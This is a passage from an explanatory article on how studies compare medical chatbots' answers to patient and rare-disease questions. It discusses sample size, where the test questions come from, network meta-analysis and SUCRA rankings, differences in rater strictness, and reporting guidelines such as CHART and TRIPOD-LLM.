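| 102 | 12 points | Jeon and colleagues |
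| 155 | 10 points | – |
| 625 | 5 points | – |

These figures are only a rough guide to the three studies, because a five-point scale can reveal somewhat smaller differences than a right-or-wrong verdict. But Kremer and colleagues analyzed each disease separately, with 20 questions at a time, which makes differences harder to detect. They reported no significant differences in correctness, which is weak evidence that the systems were equally correct.

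Biçer and Şahlı's study of retinitis pigmentosa had 30 questions. If ChatGPT and Gemini had differed on 20% of them, that would be about six questions. Even if ChatGPT were right every time the two differed, a study of that size would have only a 57% chance of a significant result.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the two chatbots differ, which researchers rarely know beforehand but can estimate roughly with a small pilot study. If the chatbots differ on only 10% of questions, detecting a 5-point gap in accuracy takes about 310 questions. When a study compares several chatbots, each pair needs a stricter significance threshold and therefore more questions.

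Few teams would have the time to evaluate answers to 625 questions. If three specialists each rated two chatbots' answers to every question, they would make 3,750 ratings, which at two minutes each would take 125 hours in total. There may also not be 625 different questions worth asking about one rare disease. A study could pool questions across many diseases, which would also make the result more general, but then no single specialist could judge all the answers.

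Most published studies are much smaller. Tam and colleagues found that in most studies, people scored 100 or fewer outputs, a total that can include several models' answers to the same question. Studies of this size can identify a chatbot that is much worse than the others, but they are generally too small to rank the best ones.

### Whether the questions are the ones people ask

A precise result can still come from the wrong questions. Kremer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of this because they checked how many of the questions from their patient organizations the European rheumatology guidelines answer. They could check only three of the four diseases because the fourth had no current guideline.

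| Disease | Fully answered | Partly answered | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjögren disease | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Lupus | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Systemic sclerosis | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Of these 60 questions, 15 had full answers in the guidelines and 29 had none. No question about family planning, emotional effects or daily life was fully answered. Kremer and colleagues don't criticize the guidelines for this, since they exist to direct treatment. But researchers who drew their test questions from a guideline would miss much of what these patients want to know, and the chatbot that did best on those test questions might not do best on the ones left out.

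Questions based on guidelines are attractive because they have a correct answer. Questions about pregnancy or returning to work are more realistic, but no guideline exists for them, so raters have to rely more on their own opinions and the scores can be less reliable.

Patient organizations' lists have limits too. The questions that Kremer and colleagues collected apply to everyone with the disease and, as the researchers acknowledge, don't cover an individual's test results, medication or sudden symptoms. The members who compile such a list have probably also lived with the disease for some time, and may have forgotten what they asked in the first week.

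### Comparisons across studies

Most chatbots have never been tested against each other on the same rare disease questions. Putting their percentages from different studies side by side is the simplest way to compare them, but also the least reliable. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of diagnosis in many fields of medicine. The best model in each study put the right diagnosis first in anywhere from 25% to 97.8% of cases. Because results vary so much between studies, a gap between two models tested separately is almost no evidence that one is more accurate.

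Counting the studies in which each chatbot did best is not a reliable way to compare their accuracy. A GPT model did best in 24 of the 30 studies, but about 20 of the 30 tested only OpenAI's models, so an OpenAI model was certain to rank first in those.

Network meta-analysis, a more careful method, uses only the differences within each study and links them through chatbots that the studies have in common. Suppose chatbot A answers 80% of questions correctly and B 70% in one study, and B scores 60% and C 50% in another. The method works with odds, the share right divided by the share wrong. A's odds are 1.71 times B's (4 ÷ 2.33), and B's are 1.5 times C's (1.5 ÷ 1). Multiplying these ratios gives an estimate that A's odds are 2.57 times C's, although no study compared A with C. On questions where C scores 50%, A should score about 72%.

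With this approach, a hard question set or a strict panel does not distort the comparison if it lowers the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for both chatbots in a study. The main assumption, which statisticians call transitivity, is that A's advantage over B would have been about the same in the study of B and C.

*Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (2025) applied the method to 168 studies published by October 2024, with 35,896 questions and 3,063 clinical cases. It excluded studies that used a programming interface, included images or didn't identify the chatbot's version. It ranked the models by SUCRA, which is roughly the share of its rivals that a model can be expected to beat. SUCRA ranges from 0 for a model that is certainly the worst to 1 for one that is certainly the best.

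| Task | Studies | Highest-ranked | SUCRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions | 105 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.92 |
| Open-ended questions | 34 | ChatGPT-4 | 0.87 |
| Right diagnosis first | 19 | Human experts | 0.90 |
| Right diagnosis in first three | 7 | Human experts | 0.71 |
| Right diagnosis in first five | 7 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.97 |

SUCRA values reflect how a model ranks against the others, so ChatGPT-4's 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of its answers were right. A model can have a high SUCRA by being only slightly better than many others. The measure also produces a ranking when the differences aren't significant. For listing the right diagnosis among the first three, human experts ranked first even though no two systems differed significantly.

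Results from the same analysis suggest that the assumption fails. Bing Chat had a SUCRA of 0.73 on exam-style questions and 0.23 on open-ended ones. The top-ranked chatbot also varied by medical field. It was Google's Bard in orthopedics, Bing Chat in urology, ChatGPT-4 in dentistry and ChatGPT-4o in radiology. If a chatbot's advantage depends on the field, an indirect comparison that combines a dentistry study with a urology study isn't reliable for either field, let alone for rare diseases.

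The check for conflicts compared direct and indirect evidence for each pair of chatbots that had both. Most pairs passed. The exceptions included Claude 2 against ChatGPT-4 on exam-style questions and Bard against ChatGPT-3.5 on open-ended ones. A few failures would be expected by chance with so many pairs. Passing is only mild reassurance, because the check misses many conflicts when the data are sparse and can't be done for two chatbots that no study has compared directly.

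The cut-off for an accurate answer on a rating scale can change how chatbots compare. For open-ended questions, the analysis counted answers that raters had called "good" or "accurate", but each study set its own cut-off on its own scale. In the Korean ratings, ChatGPT's odds of an accurate answer were 10.5 times Perplexity's if only scores of 4 and 5 count as accurate, and 5.5 times if 3s also count. Gemini's odds were 1.35 times Claude's with the stricter cut-off but 0.75 times Claude's with the looser one. Combining two studies with different cut-offs in a network could therefore produce a conflict or a ranking that came entirely from the cut-offs.

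Studies that measure different qualities are even harder to compare. *The readability and quality paradox* compared chatbot answers about chest pain in children and found that Perplexity scored significantly higher than ChatGPT and Gemini on four instruments, including DISCERN and the JAMA benchmarks. Combining that result with Perplexity's last place in the Korean study would give it a middling rank that describes neither its sources nor its correctness.

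### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers could make separate studies comparable by including some of the same questions in each. The 80 rheumatology questions are available for this, and Kremer and colleagues suggest reusing them to follow chatbots over time. But shared questions alone aren't enough to explain why a score changed. If ChatGPT averages 4.3 in one study and 3.9 in the next, the chatbot may have got worse or the second panel may be stricter.

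When different panels rate two chatbots, having both panels also score the same set of archived answers can separate differences in accuracy from differences in rater strictness. If the second panel rates the same 20 archived answers 0.4 points lower than the first, that whole difference is probably due to the raters. Each rater has to score 20 extra answers. The correction assumes that the second panel is equally strict with all kinds of answers, and testing this requires a mix of good and bad archived answers. Publicly available questions also risk data leakage, since chatbots may have been trained on them. A research group could keep some of its questions private, but then other groups couldn't use them.

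Publishing every answer is cheaper and probably does more good. A later team can mix the old answers with new ones, hide their origin and have one panel score them all on the same scale. The team can also apply a different definition of accuracy or look for errors that the first panel missed. The main drawback is that medicine changes, so raters need to know whether to judge old answers by the standards of the time or by today's.

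Better statistics can extract more from the ratings a study already has. *Quality and Readability of ChatGPT and Gemini Responses to Patient Questions*, a study of the acne drug isotretinoin, used a mixed model. This kind of analysis estimates the difference between the chatbots while allowing for the fact that some questions are harder and some raters stricter:

score = chatbot + question + rater + remaining variation

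The version for rating scales doesn't assume that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. Besides terms for the question and the rater, the model needs a term for each individual answer, which the isotretinoin paper doesn't list. When ChatGPT gives an unusually poor answer to an easy question, all the raters mark it down together, and the question and rater terms don't account for that. Without a term for the answer, the analysis still counts several ratings of the same answer as partly separate evidence. With only three or four raters, any model will also estimate the differences between raters poorly.

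Reporting guidelines deal with a more basic problem, which is that readers often can't tell what a study did. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, present CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool. They began with a review of 137 studies, fewer than 40% of which reported key details such as the date of the questions and the number of chat sessions. After a survey of 531 people and three meetings of a 48-member panel, they settled on 12 items with 39 parts. Researchers should report, among other things:

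- the name, version and release date of the model and the chatbot
- the exact prompts, where they came from, and whether patients helped to write them
- the date and place of each query, and whether each question had its own chat session
- every answer in full
- how the researchers defined a correct answer, who judged it, and whether the judges were blinded
- how they chose the number of questions
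- how they tested whether answers were repeatable, if they did

Two other guidelines overlap with it. TRIPOD-LLM extends an older reporting standard for medical prediction models to language models, and researchers have used it in diagnostic studies such as *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*. Tam and colleagues propose QUEST, a framework for planning how people score a model's output. Raters judge the quality of the information, the model's understanding and reasoning, how the answer is expressed, whether it could do harm, and how much they trust it. The framework also covers how to choose raters and statistical tests. The bone stress study based its rating method on QUEST.

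Adoption of reporting guidelines is uneven. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that one cited TRIPOD-LLM and none published its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used TRIPOD-LLM to check published studies of kidney disease and found that many left out details of the model and the prompts. CHART seems to be spreading among studies of patients' questions. The diabetic nerve pain study and *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which covers bacterial vaginosis, both used it.

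Following a guideline doesn't make a comparison valid. Huo and colleagues point out that CHART is not a tool for judging a study's quality, and that no such tool existed for these studies. A team could ask ten chatbots only one question and still complete the whole checklist, although readers would then be able to see that there was only one question. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* shows how this can help. It followed CHART, specified that its unit of analysis was the answer, and warned readers not to treat the results as permanent rankings.

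### When a rough ranking is still useful

A patient could reasonably object that this standard is too strict, because people have to choose a chatbot today and can't wait for a study with 625 questions. If two chatbots cost the same and are equally easy to use, choosing the one with the higher score makes sense even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

A significance test reduces the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but someone who must choose a chatbot anyway only needs to know which is more likely to be better. Under the pessimistic assumption used for the Korean scores, and with no other reason to prefer either chatbot, there was about an 84% chance that ChatGPT was truly better than Claude on such questions. The expected benefit of choosing ChatGPT was small, at 0.11 points on a five-point scale, but there was no drawback to offset it.

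The argument works only if the comparison was fair. A small test with the same questions and blinded raters gives an uncertain result, but it still picks the better chatbot more often than not. If one chatbot had easier questions, or if the scale gave points for visible links when the patient cared about correct facts, the worse chatbot could rank higher, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

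A rough ranking is most useful for avoiding a poor choice. In Korean, Perplexity scored far below the other three chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues also found a large gap between GPT-4 and the small open models they tested on lymphatic diseases. Someone using the same versions in the same language for similar questions had good reason to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The ranking becomes less useful as the versions, language or questions change. A Korean parent who read Jeon and colleagues' results in March 2025 could have acted on them, but by December 2026 those results are only a weak reason to avoid Perplexity.

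Rankings are much less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Nobody could have predicted Claude's mistake about Down syndrome from its average in the Korean study, and a second opinion would have helped a parent with that question more than knowing which chatbot ranked higher.
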